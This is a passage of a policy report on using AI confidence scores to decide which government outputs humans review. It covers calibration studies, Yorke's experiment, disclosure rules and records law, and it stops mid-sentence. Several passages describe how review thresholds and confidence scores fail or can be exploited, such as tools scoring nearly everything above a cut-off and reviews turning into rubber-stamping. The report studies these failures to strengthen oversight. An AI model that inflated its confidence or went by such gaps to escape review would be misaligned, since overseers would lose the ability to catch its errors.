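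A language model writes text in short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each. If it files a letter under "housing" and that word had a probability of 0.97, software can record 0.97 as the score. But this score is the probability of the word given the preceding text, not the probability that the letter is about housing. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and measured the probabilities of those answers after different prompts. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The prompt also changed how the answers ranked by score, so it would affect which ones reached a reviewer. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities.

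An agency can ask a model to state how confident it is in each answer. This works with any model, but models tend to reuse a few round numbers. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested nine models on yes-or-no questions. Stated confidence ranked the answers surprisingly well, but the models used only between one and 13 distinct confidence levels. GPT-4o-mini used only two levels on one set of questions, so an agency with enough staff to review 30% of its answers might have found no cut-off that sent reviewers close to that share.

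Another method is to ask the same question several times and treat agreement between the answers as confidence. This exposes unstable answers, but a model that misapplies a benefit rule may misapply it every time. The method also costs more to run and doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues combined the answers to ten reworded prompts, which raised a weak model's ranking score from 0.80 to 0.95 (1 is perfect) but lowered GPT-4o-mini's from 0.96 to 0.91 on the same questions.

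A second model can also check the first one's work, although two models trained on similar text may share mistakes. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested models that look for false or unsupported statements. Most of the models designed to give probabilities assigned a confidence of 0.9 or more to between 10% and 30% of their wrong verdicts. Their overconfidence depended more on the dataset than on the model, so a checker's record on news articles may not predict how it handles tribunal decisions.

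### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is how closely confidence scores match how often outputs are correct. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are correct. *Ranking* is how reliably correct outputs get higher scores than incorrect ones. Scores can be well calibrated but rank outputs poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose 90 of 1,000 summaries are incorrect and every summary gets a confidence score of 0.91. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but the agency can't use them to choose which summaries to review. If the 910 correct summaries instead got 0.6 and the 90 incorrect ones got 0.5, a cut-off between the two scores would send reviewers all the incorrect summaries and only those, even though the scores would be badly calibrated.

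The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In one of Gupta's tests on IT help desk tickets, GPT-4o-mini stated a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket and was right on 45.9% of them. Recalibration, which adjusts scores to match measured accuracy, changed every score to 0.480. That was close to the overall accuracy, but the AUROC was still 0.5 because every ticket still had the same score.

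Recalibration did not make GPT-4.1's confidence scores better at identifying errors in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). The model's token probabilities averaged 0.973 on a task where it was right 53% of the time. Recalibration lowered the average to 0.531, but the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.644 to 0.623. A supplier can therefore truthfully advertise excellent calibration for a score that barely helps reviewers find errors.

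*Jev in Medicine* (2026) found that GPT-6 Sol attached a probability of at least 0.9 to 180 of its 237 errors on medical questions. Jev, a model designed to give probabilities, did so for only 48 of its 346 errors. At any given level of accuracy, Jev's scores did not let users accept more answers without review than GPT-6 Sol's did, although these counts make Jev look much safer.

A model can estimate its overall success rate accurately and still hand the wrong cases to reviewers. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained one model to decide which maths problems to attempt. It chose to attempt 82.4% of them and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, slightly fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

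### Results for recent models

*EarthRecord* (2026) asked models questions about changes in land use visible in satellite images and recorded their stated confidence.

| Model | Answers stated at 0.9 or above | Share of those that were right | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 98.9% | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 80.5% | 0.67 |
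| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.8% | 100% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 0.79 |

If an agency reviewed every answer with a confidence score below 0.9, its staff would check 98% of Opus 5.5's answers but only 11% of Gemini 3 Flash's, and 15% of the Gemini answers they skipped would be wrong. The two models need different cut-offs, so an agency that changes its model has to set the cut-off again.

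Newer models don't always give better confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions and calculated each model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and guessing at random while stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newest models in the test. An agency that switches to a small model to save money could lose more in the quality of its confidence scores than in accuracy.

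Models can also signal doubt by declining to answer. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right. Its net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered about 9%. So it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For one version of Gemini 4 that share was 4%, though a model can also lower its share by declining many questions.

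Some of the progress is real. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models' verdicts fit their stated confidence better than older models' did. *GLiDE* (2026) describes a model trained to give calibrated probabilities, which gave 56% of its answers a confidence above 0.9 and got 97.4% of those right. Its average calibration error still ranged from 1.8% on language tasks to 7.5% on knowledge questions. On very hard problems, scores can be far off. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 open mathematical conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It put its average chance at 61.7% and settled 10.3%, according to Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*

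An update that makes a tool more accurate can make its confidence scores less useful. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that training models for accuracy often weakened the models' own confidence signals. A separate score based on the model's internal activity remained largely useful, but only after the researchers refitted it to the retrained model. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) similarly argues that training models to be helpful and safe worsens their calibration.

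### Yorke's eight set-ups

The parliamentary questions in Yorke's experiment, mentioned earlier, were ones that MPs asked the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 of them into 21 policy topics. Human coders had already labelled the questions, so accuracy meant agreement with their labels. The default set-up gave the model a description of each topic, a rule for choosing between them and six examples. Other set-ups left out the examples, asked for reasoning first, named the period or the MP's party, or let the model answer in free text.

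Accuracy across the eight set-ups ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, with no statistically significant differences, so an official comparing these figures could reasonably have picked any set-up. But 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different set-ups, and for 17.9%, the label matched the human coding under some set-ups but not others. When Yorke ran the default set-up five times without altering it, only 5.4% of questions changed label at least once. The repeats took place five months after the main experiment, so changes to the model in between may explain some of this gap.

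Agreement between set-ups was a poor guide to accuracy. All eight set-ups gave the same label to 908 questions, and 191 of those labels, or 21%, differed from the human coding. An agency that let unanimous answers skip review would have missed all 191. Some of those labels may be defensible, because a question can cover several topics. When an MP asked for help for a women's refuge in financial crisis, the human coders and five set-ups filed the question under crime, while three chose social welfare.

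Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sent any output with a score below 0.99 to a reviewer. With the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs. Of the rest, 83.6% were right, compared with 69.6% of all outputs. By these figures, about 365 of the 1,200 labels were wrong, and the rule would have sent about 239 of those (65%) to reviewers. That is much better than chance, but about 126 wrong labels would have gone unreviewed.

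With a prompt for explicit step-by-step reasoning, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of outputs, or about 11. These outputs included about six of the roughly 378 wrong labels.

Part of the range across the eight set-ups, from 0.9% to 41.0%, comes from a flaw in how the software extracted the scores. It took the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic code at one chosen position in the text. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, that position could come before the final answer. The score might then have nothing to do with the label, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. The flaw does show that an agency could run a faulty review rule without noticing, because the software would still attach a plausible number to every output.

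No reviewers took part, so the experiment can't show how many of the flagged errors people would have corrected. It also covers only one task and one model that is now well behind the best, so the exact percentages probably won't apply to other tools.

### What official documents ask for

Yorke also examined 37 British and EU documents that set expectations for testing AI, and found that they leave most measures and thresholds to the organisations involved. The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to test them against predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, but lets the supplier choose both. Britain's AI Playbook asks public bodies to identify objective measures without prescribing any. Other British guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to trained reviewers, and recommends testing the triggers for doing so.

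Some guidance comes close to addressing the problems in the experiment. For example, a guide by six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times. But the documents don't consistently recommend that organisations report how many individual answers change between set-ups, which errors the set-ups share, or how the software obtains its scores. A department using the step-by-step set-up could truthfully say that trained staff review its uncertain outputs, even though they would see fewer than one in 100 of all outputs.

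Yorke accepts that organisations may need to choose their own measures because they know their own work. Yorke proposes that they justify their choices in a short record of the tested version, the results, any excluded cases and the review rule. The study covers what the documents require and not what agencies do. One researcher coded the documents with help from AI and checked every entry.

### Where scores have helped

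The evidence for score-based review is stronger where developers trained the score on labelled examples of the same task. For their content-screening system, Bachar and colleagues trained a small statistical model on past cases to predict when the main model was wrong. It combined the main model's token probabilities, stated confidence and reports that a case was inconclusive.

The combined score was tested with GPT-4o-mini on about 900 decisions about harmful text, 150 of which were wrong. The reported accuracy figures imply that it sent 148 decisions to review, including about 105 of the errors. The simple score that needs the least computation, based on token probabilities alone, sent 331 to review, including about 117 of the errors. The combined score therefore found nearly as many errors while sending less than half as many decisions to review.

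The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues put the cost at $127 with no review and $38 with the combined score, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes and that a review costs 64% as much as an error. But their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice, because it leaves out the loss from that error and then subtracts the same loss again. If the benefit were counted once, the cost with the combined score would be about $118, and the simple score would cost far more than no review.

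With this score, about 45 of the 752 decisions that skipped review (6%) were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable when an error costs little more than a review. But it is above the 4.2% at which the benefits office in the earlier example should start reviewing, so that office could not let those outputs skip review.

Results were weaker on a harder set of videos in 12 languages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the combined score reduced reviewers' work by sending them only 20 of about 300 decisions. The figures imply that these included about eight of the 45 errors, so about 37 errors went unreviewed.

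Gupta's best results also came from trained classifiers. The simple one described earlier was trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. At Gupta's assumed costs, its review rule cut the total cost by 38.1% compared with routing everything automatically. Agencies may already have similar training data in their records of past reviews, if those records include ordinary cases as well as ones that looked doubtful.

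### Omitted facts and changed rules

A confidence score for a summary describes the text that the model wrote. If an asylum summary leaves out a threat, it contains no words about the threat that could receive a low probability. Asking the model how confident it is that the summary is complete could help if the model rereads the transcript, but it may miss the same passage again.

The closest evidence comes from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six labs on questions where the evidence they needed was buried in other material. Of their 167 wrong answers, 120 came with a stated confidence above 80 out of 100 and only 15 with a confidence below 50. The test covered answers to specific questions, not omissions from summaries. A model writing a summary has even less to alert it to a missing fact, because nobody has asked about it.

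Outdated rules cause a similar problem. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* says that the training data for Claude Opus 5 ends in May 2026. If a benefit rule changed in June and the agency doesn't supply the new text, the model can give the old answer with high confidence because that answer matches its training data. Repeated runs would probably produce the same answer, as would a second model trained on data from the same period. The date checks described earlier are a better way to find these outputs.

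### Tests before an output can skip review

Before an agency uses confidence scores to exempt any output from review, it needs to test the exact combination of model, prompt and score-extracting software it plans to use. Specialists who haven't seen the scores should check a random sample of outputs against the full files and the current rules, to find the omissions and outdated answers that the scores are likely to miss.

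The agency can then compare the share of outputs that the score flags with the share of all errors that those outputs contain. If the score flags 36% of outputs and they contain 36% of the errors, it is no better than picking outputs at random. The agency also needs the error rate among the unflagged outputs, overall and for each serious kind of error and each large group of claimants. A score that flags most wrong dates but few omitted threats might justify a quick check of dates, but it can't justify skipping the comparison with the transcript.

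Small samples can make a score look safer than it is. In Gupta's study, one language model set-up had 19 tickets that scored high enough to skip review, and it got all 19 right. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy still ran from 82.4% to 100%, so its true error rate on such tickets could be as high as about one in six.

Yorke's figures illustrate why audits after launch have to include a random sample of unflagged outputs. With the default set-up, reviewers who saw only the 432 flagged labels would have found more than half of them wrong, and might have concluded that the rule was working well. But another 126 wrong labels were not flagged, and a random sample of 200 unflagged labels would have contained about 33 of them. With the step-by-step set-up, a sample of the same size would have contained about 63 wrong labels, enough to show that the score was hardly helping.

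A sample of that size costs £4,000 at £20 a review. The agency should mix the sampled outputs into the reviewers' ordinary work without labelling them, since a reviewer who knows that an output scored highly may check it less carefully.

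## What agencies must publish about human review, and what they do publish

An agency that tests its confidence scores and its reviewers will know how often its AI tool is wrong and how many of the errors people catch. Very few disclosure rules require it to publish either figure. Most require an agency to say that it uses AI, and some require it to describe what its staff do, but the agency can usually comply without saying how many outputs they check.

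### Notices to the person affected

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments using systems at Level II or above to tell people, before a decision, that an automated system will make it "in whole or in part". "In part" covers tools that only assist an official. The notice must be in plain language and appear in every channel the department uses to deliver the service. After the decision, the department must explain how and why it reached it. At Levels III and IV, it must also publish a description of the system, including how it supports decisions and the results of any reviews or audits. Audit results might include an error rate, but the directive doesn't require one. Departments also don't have to state in the notice whether an official compares the output with the file. The directive is government policy and binds most federal departments.

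Under Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act, organisations that use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about people must tell those people so. Article 86 also entitles someone who suffers a significant adverse decision to a clear explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", but only on request. An agency could hardly give that explanation without describing what its official did, though it need not include error rates or review rates. Both articles are binding law, but the EU has delayed some duties, including Article 26(11), until December 2027. Article 86 depends on the same high-risk list, so it will probably help few people before then. Neither article applies if a supplier successfully classifies a summarising tool as preparatory.

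France has had a binding rule for longer. When a public body bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing, the decision must carry an explicit notice saying so. A fully automated decision can be void if the notice is missing. On request, the body must also disclose the degree and manner in which the processing contributed to the decision, the data and their sources, the parameters and their weights, and the operations performed. The first of these disclosures comes closest to describing human review. These rules suit a points formula, whose weights a claimant can check, much better than a language model with billions of parameters. It is also unclear whether a decision is "based on" algorithmic processing when an official has only read an AI summary.

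Britain and Finland require agencies to give notice when software makes a decision by itself, but not when an official takes a meaningful part in it, even if the official relies on an incomplete AI output.

### The asylum applicants nobody told

In June 2026 Alsherif and Deen wrote that nobody tells asylum applicants in Britain when the Home Office uses AI in their case, and that applicants cannot see or correct the summaries of their own interviews. The Home Office has published its evaluation of the pilots of these tools, but an applicant who reads it still doesn't know whether a caseworker used a summary in her case or what that summary left out.

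Three barristers, Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, argued in March 2026 that this is probably unlawful. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes their opinion, which the Open Rights Group commissioned. Because a mistake could have such grave consequences, they say, the common law duty of procedural fairness gives applicants a right to know that the Home Office is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries. They consider the case strongest for interview summaries, which applicants are well placed to correct. The argument applies even if a caseworker genuinely makes every decision, so it could protect applicants whom the rules on automated decisions don't cover.

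A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which does not have the force of a court ruling. The Home Office could reply that fairness has never obliged officials to hand over their working notes, and that the interview transcript is the evidence that counts. But a caseworker's notes record what she took from the transcript, while she may read an AI summary before the transcript, or instead of it if she is short of time.

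Showing applicants their summaries would also help catch omissions, the errors that reviewers are worst equipped to find. An applicant who described a threat can see that the summary omits it without searching fifty pages. Applicants would often need a translation and some legal help, and those without either might miss the omission too, so this could supplement a caseworker's check but not replace it.

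The Home Office publicly defends its AI tools by saying that trained caseworkers make the decisions. According to Alsherif and Deen, after a parliamentary question in April 2026 it confirmed that it had not followed the principles in the government's AI Playbook, and referred to the pilots to explain why. They object that the Playbook came out in February 2025, before the department fully rolled out either tool. The department has refused to release the prompt that produces the summaries, and has published no data protection assessment, equality assessment or operating procedure for either tool.

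### Registers for the public

Britain, the United States, Canada and the EU each have a public register of government AI, or a law that provides for one.

| Register | What agencies must say about human review | Binding? | Error or review rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | How people review outputs or make decisions, their training, and routes of appeal | Government policy for central departments, not statute | Space for the model's performance; no review rate |
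| US inventory of AI uses | Nothing directly; for deployed high-impact uses, whether there is operator training, a fail-safe and an appeal process | Yes; statute requires the inventory and OMB sets the fields | Neither |
| Canadian impact assessments | Whether the system assists or replaces a person, and whether staff can override it and log overrides | Government policy | Neither |
| EU database | A summary of the public body's assessment of effects on rights, which must cover human oversight | Yes, but tied to the delayed high-risk rules | Accuracy may appear in the supplier's instructions; no review rate |

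The British standard gives departments the most room to describe review. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public and tools that deal with the public directly. Departments describe human decisions and review in one field, in their own words. The entry could be as brief as "A caseworker makes the final decision" or as detailed as a full account of who compares what with what. Other fields cover training, appeals, and how often and how widely staff use the tool.

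Neither asylum tool had an entry in June 2026, according to Alsherif and Deen. An entry would have described the safeguards in one place, whereas readers now have to piece them together from an evaluation and several ministerial answers. But the Home Office could have completed every field without revealing that specialists check only a tiny share of the summaries.

The EU's database will put entries on police, migration and asylum systems in a section that the public cannot see, so an asylum tool like Britain's would be hidden there too.

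### An entry in the American inventory

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists every field that American agencies may have to complete. For a deployed high-impact use, nine fields concern risk management. Agencies choose from set answers on whether they have tested the system, assessed its impact, had it independently reviewed, set up monitoring, trained its operators, and provided a fail-safe and an appeal process. They also describe the system's potential impacts and how they sought feedback. An agency can therefore report that it tested a tool without reporting the results. No field covers the share of outputs that people check, or whether the agency notifies the people affected.

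Uses that are not high-impact escape even these questions. One is entry 57 in the inventory of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as described in National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026):

| Field | Entry 57 |
|---|---|
| Stage of development | Pilot |
| What the system produces | Summaries of public comments, and draft responses to them |
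| High-impact? | No, because the output is not the "principal basis" for decisions |

This shows that one regional office, Region 8, is trying out a language model on public comments, but not which proposals the comments were about. The EPA's reason for the rating implies that officials base their decisions on something other than the summaries, presumably the comments themselves. A commenter would most want to know whether officials read all the comments or only the ones that the summary makes look important.

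OMB lets agencies report 20 common kinds of AI use collectively instead of listing each use separately, unless a particular use is high-impact. These kinds include writing first drafts, summarising long reports and searching agency information. An American police agency that used an assistant the way West Midlands Police used Copilot might have disclosed only that its staff use AI to search for information.

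Agencies also publish plans for complying with the White House's AI rules. The National Archives (2025), for instance, requires "human review and validation for all AI-generated outputs" from its approved assistant. Few agencies promise to review every output, but under this requirement a glance at a draft could count as review.

### How well American agencies comply

OMB published the combined inventory on 14 April 2026. It listed 3,611 uses, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally based on OMB's file, counts 445 of them as high-impact. Only 16 of the 445 entries list an established appeal process. Another 78 list one as in progress, 34 are marked not applicable, and 317 have no answer.

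Roughly seven in ten systems have blank answers, though AI Analytics describes this as seven in ten agencies not answering. OMB requires answers only for fully deployed systems, so many of the blanks may be legitimate. Of the 128 completed entries, one in eight reports an established appeal process, and 37, or 29%, report an established fail-safe. The tally labels the latter a "human failsafe", but OMB's question doesn't mention a person, so an automatic shut-off would also count.

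Some agencies have published late or not at all. The Small Business Administration released its first inventory in March 2026, although the requirements date back to 2020. It listed seven uses, according to MeriTalk. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that officials could not determine why the agency had not published earlier inventories, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. The EPA published its inventory in February, after the 28 January deadline.

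Even an annual inventory published on time can be well behind what agencies are using. Immigration and border agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that checks faces and fingerprints against government records, in May 2025. FedScoop reports that Homeland Security added it to the inventory only after journalists at 404 Media had revealed its use.

Agencies have sometimes had to disclose less because they promised human review. Just Security found that under earlier rules, Homeland Security rated some AI uses as not affecting people's rights because a human reviews the output. Just Security objected that the output could still contribute to a prosecution. Having a human reviewer is no longer enough to lower the rating, but the 2025 inventory still gives a lower rating to 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact.

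The documents behind the inventory are harder to get. Unlike Canadian departments, American agencies don't have to publish their impact assessments. In March 2026 PEER, which represents public employees, and another group requested the EPA's assessments under the Freedom of Information Act. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA's Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026) says that the agency withheld its final assessments on the grounds that they were part of its internal deliberations, and that it had no records in 13 other categories of the request. PEER announced an appeal on 15 September. Confidentiality can help officials discuss a tool frankly before they decide to use it, but that is a weaker reason to withhold a finished assessment of a tool already in use, and the EPA could have redacted the sensitive passages.

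Agencies must publish summaries of their waivers with the reasons for them. Under OMB's rules, they can't withhold an AI use from publication to avoid embarrassment. If they withhold one for a legitimate reason, such as security, they must still count any waivers that apply to it. The public can therefore learn more about the safeguards an agency has formally waived than about how well the remaining ones work.

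### AI in rulemaking

Before an American agency issues a regulation, it must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. Several agencies now use AI in this process. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to the same article.

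The Transportation Department also plans to draft rules with AI. Engadget's *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations* (2026) cites meeting notes, obtained by the news organisation ProPublica, in which the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said of the rules, "We want good enough." *Don't Believe the Hype*, Skerry's memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that one employee expects the department's rule-writers will only proofread what the model produces. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Skerry argues that checking every item in an AI-written record and looking for omissions would probably take longer than having experts write the record.

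These general plans don't show whether AI helped write a particular rule. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the law professor Bridget Dooling points out that agencies don't acknowledge their use of AI in specific rulemakings and that AI text can pass undetected. Anyone who wants to challenge an improper use therefore doesn't know which rule to challenge. Courts also normally presume that officials have done their work properly, so a challenger needs evidence before a judge will look beyond the published reasons.

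Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that existing law may already require agencies to disclose their use of AI. Courts have long interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs American rulemaking, to require agencies to disclose the data and assumptions behind a proposal and explain any computer models they relied on. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, tested this argument in a comment on a proposed civil service rule. It asked whether the agency had used AI. If so, it requested the prompts and outputs, and asked how staff had used the outputs and what "quality control and validation" they had performed.

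Ascher concedes that the duty may not cover every use. An AI estimate of what a rule will cost seems much like the computer models in the older cases, unlike correcting grammar. Using AI to sort comments is harder to classify. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* reports that Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and file them by topic. An agency might argue that if this needed no special notice, sorting them with software doesn't either.

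Software probably differs from a human contractor in scale and intent. A careless contractor might misfile some comments, but a single prompt can make software discount a whole category of them. At the same panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights worried that officials could tell a tool to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. Commenters can partly check for this, because the final rule must answer significant points and they can see if theirs is missing. But they can't tell whether an official considered the point and thought it insignificant, or never read it because the tool had left it out.

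Agencies have their own reasons to keep good records of their review. Lauren McFerran, of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, told the panel that courts look for a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision, and that an opaque tool can obscure this connection. A court might uphold a rule with sound published reasons regardless of who drafted it. But if a model wrote the reasons and officials merely approved them, a court could doubt that those reasons explain the decision. Dooling thinks even a "human in the loop" is not enough for significant rules, because AI systems cannot make policy decisions that depend on values.

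Groups that want to know more have sued. On 1 October 2025 the Democracy Forward Foundation sued four agencies, including OMB, for not answering requests for records about AI in rulemaking, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). The foundation wants the AI systems' inputs and outputs and the guidance on analysing comments. Student Defense (2025) sued the Education Department a day later over its alleged use of AI to review and answer comments. Suits like these can succeed only if the agencies kept the prompts and outputs.

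### Records for auditors and courts

In 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency asked ChatGPT whether grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities came under diversity programmes that officials wanted to cut, and told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters. Government Executive reports that this came to light through a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. A reviewer could have learned very little from such short answers, and the court needed records to find out what the staff had asked.

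On 21 August 2026 the National Archives issued *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which covers when officials must keep AI material. Whether the material is a federal record depends on what staff do with it, including whether they rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system. Using an AI platform does not by itself create a record. If an employee asks an AI system early research questions and never uses or shares the answers, the exchange probably isn't a record. Prompts and outputs that staff save in an agency system and use for official business probably are records.

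Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026) reported that uses of programs such as Gemini and ChatGPT are probably not records, but the National Archives guidance applies this only to the commercial software itself. A ChatGPT summary that an official saves and relies on can still be a record.

Agencies do not have to keep every AI record permanently. The National Archives says that some AI records will be "intermediary", meaning that staff used them to create a later record, and that agencies may destroy these once the later record exists. Others are "transitory", meaning that agencies need them for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations. Agencies may destroy these when they no longer need them.

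Suppose the officer from the earlier example reads an AI summary of a 60-page disability file and then writes a letter ending the woman's benefit. If she saves the summary in the case file, the agency should keep it for as long as it must keep the file. If the agency treats the summary as an intermediary record, it may delete it after she writes the letter. If she read the summary on a commercial website and never saved it, the guidance doesn't settle whether the agency must keep it. She relied on it in a decision, but an agency has not necessarily "received" information that stays on an outside platform. In the last two cases, an appeal judge could read the letter and the full file but not the summary that left out the doctor's evidence. Without the summaries, an auditor could not count how many faulty ones the officer caught.

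Other laws may require longer retention, and the guidance doesn't cover disclosure in lawsuits. Agencies can also set stricter rules. For example, the National Archives suggests that an agency may require staff who search for records with AI to keep their prompts, in case they later have to describe the search under oath. An agency could similarly keep each AI output used in a benefits decision, along with the reviewer's corrections, until the appeal deadline has passed.

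Once its delayed duties start, the EU AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match, so an auditor could check whether two people did so. For other high-risk systems, a log may show what the software did but not whether anyone reviewed it. Logs may also be deleted before an asylum appeal ends, because an appeal can easily take more than six months.

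## What a disclosure should say and how people respond to it

The public can hardly test an agency's statement that "a human reviews all outputs," because even a quick glance counts as review. The statement would be false only if nobody had opened one of the outputs, and outsiders have no way to find such an output.

The disclosure can also stay true after the review it describes has stopped working. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human approval of each decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. An agency could publish its disclosure in good faith at launch, and the wording could still be accurate after its caseload had tripled and reviewers had begun approving outputs without checking them.

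In a useful disclosure, the agency makes a specific claim that could be shown to be false, such as how many minutes the review took or which documents the reviewer checked. People disagree about how much else a disclosure should include.

### A short notice, a full record or both

People may be more likely to read a notice if it is short. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) put notices about AI use above news articles and told 40 participants to read them first. Six later said they had missed or skipped the notice in at least one session. Someone opening a letter about her rent has more on her mind than those participants did, and three sentences can tell her what the tool did in her case and whom to call.

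Supporters of a full record accept that few claimants will open it. They intend it for advice workers, journalists, auditors and lawyers, any of whom might find a fault that affects thousands of people. Figures also let outsiders compare one quarter with the next. Yorke's proposed assurance record would serve these readers. Yorke would also have agencies state which properties of a tool they have not tested, since few would volunteer this.

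An agency can publish both a detailed record and a short notice in the letter that points to it. Of the 34 people whose answers Prajod and colleagues analysed, 22 preferred the detailed notice and 11 the single line. Eight of those 11 suggested a design that would let them open the details if they wanted. The short notice may reassure people more than the full record would. If the record shows that officers miss three errors in ten, a letter that mentions only "a check by a trained officer" is misleading.

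A detailed disclosure can also help people get around the checks, which is why German law restricts what tax offices may publish about their risk software. Agencies and suppliers can exploit a published threshold too. If an agency promises to review every output with a confidence score below 0.9, and a new version of the tool scores nearly everything at 0.95, the agency can keep its promise while reviewing almost nothing.

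An agency can manage most of the risk that disclosure will help people avoid review. It can publish the type of trigger and give the exact cut-off only to an auditor. It can also announce random checks, because knowing about them doesn't help anyone avoid them. Publishing the number of reviews and the error rate among outputs that skipped review would show when a threshold had stopped working.

The objection that disclosure gives false reassurance is harder to answer, because an agency could publish all these figures and still leave the claimant no way to use them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the official who uses the system, and that what matters is whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A disclosure fails that test if it describes the reviewer in detail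 but omits the phone number a claimant would call to question the decision.

### A model disclosure for an invented tool

Sill (2026), in *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, gives the example of a screening system that wrongly marks a benefit application as suspicious or incomplete and so delays help. The disclosure below covers one quarter for an imaginary tool that could make this mistake, and all its figures are invented.

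| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Use of the output | The tool marks renewal forms for a housing benefit "complete" or "incomplete". If a form is incomplete, we write to ask for evidence, and payments stop if we get no answer in 28 days. |
| Known failures | The tool misses documents photographed sideways and some joint tenancy agreements. We have not tested it on handwritten letters. |
| Date of sources | Benefit rules in force on 1 July 2026. We switch the tool off within two working days of a rule change. |
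| Error rate and sample | Specialists compared 400 randomly chosen marks with the full files. Of 200 "incomplete" marks, 30 were wrong (15%, likely range 10–21%). Of 200 "complete" marks, 6 were wrong (3%, likely range 1–6%). |
| Which outputs we review | All 3,000 "incomplete" marks, and 500 of the 9,000 "complete" marks, chosen at random. |
| What the reviewer consults | Every document the claimant sent, the phone log and the current rules. Our letter lists the documents the officer opened. |
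| Time allowed | At least 12 minutes a form. Officers logged 735 hours on 3,500 reviews. |
| How often reviewers change the output | Officers changed 360 of the 3,000 "incomplete" marks (12%). In a test, they caught 70 of 100 planted errors and spoiled 7 of 400 correct marks. |
| Who answers for it | The head of housing benefits. |
| How to get a fresh human look | Call the number in the letter. An officer who has not seen the case will check it within ten working days, and payments continue until then. |

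The entry for who is accountable names a post rather than a person because staff move on. Yorke notes that British transparency records do the same. Whoever holds the post should control the caseload, since the officer who reviews the forms can't give herself more time.

The letter to the claimant could then be short:

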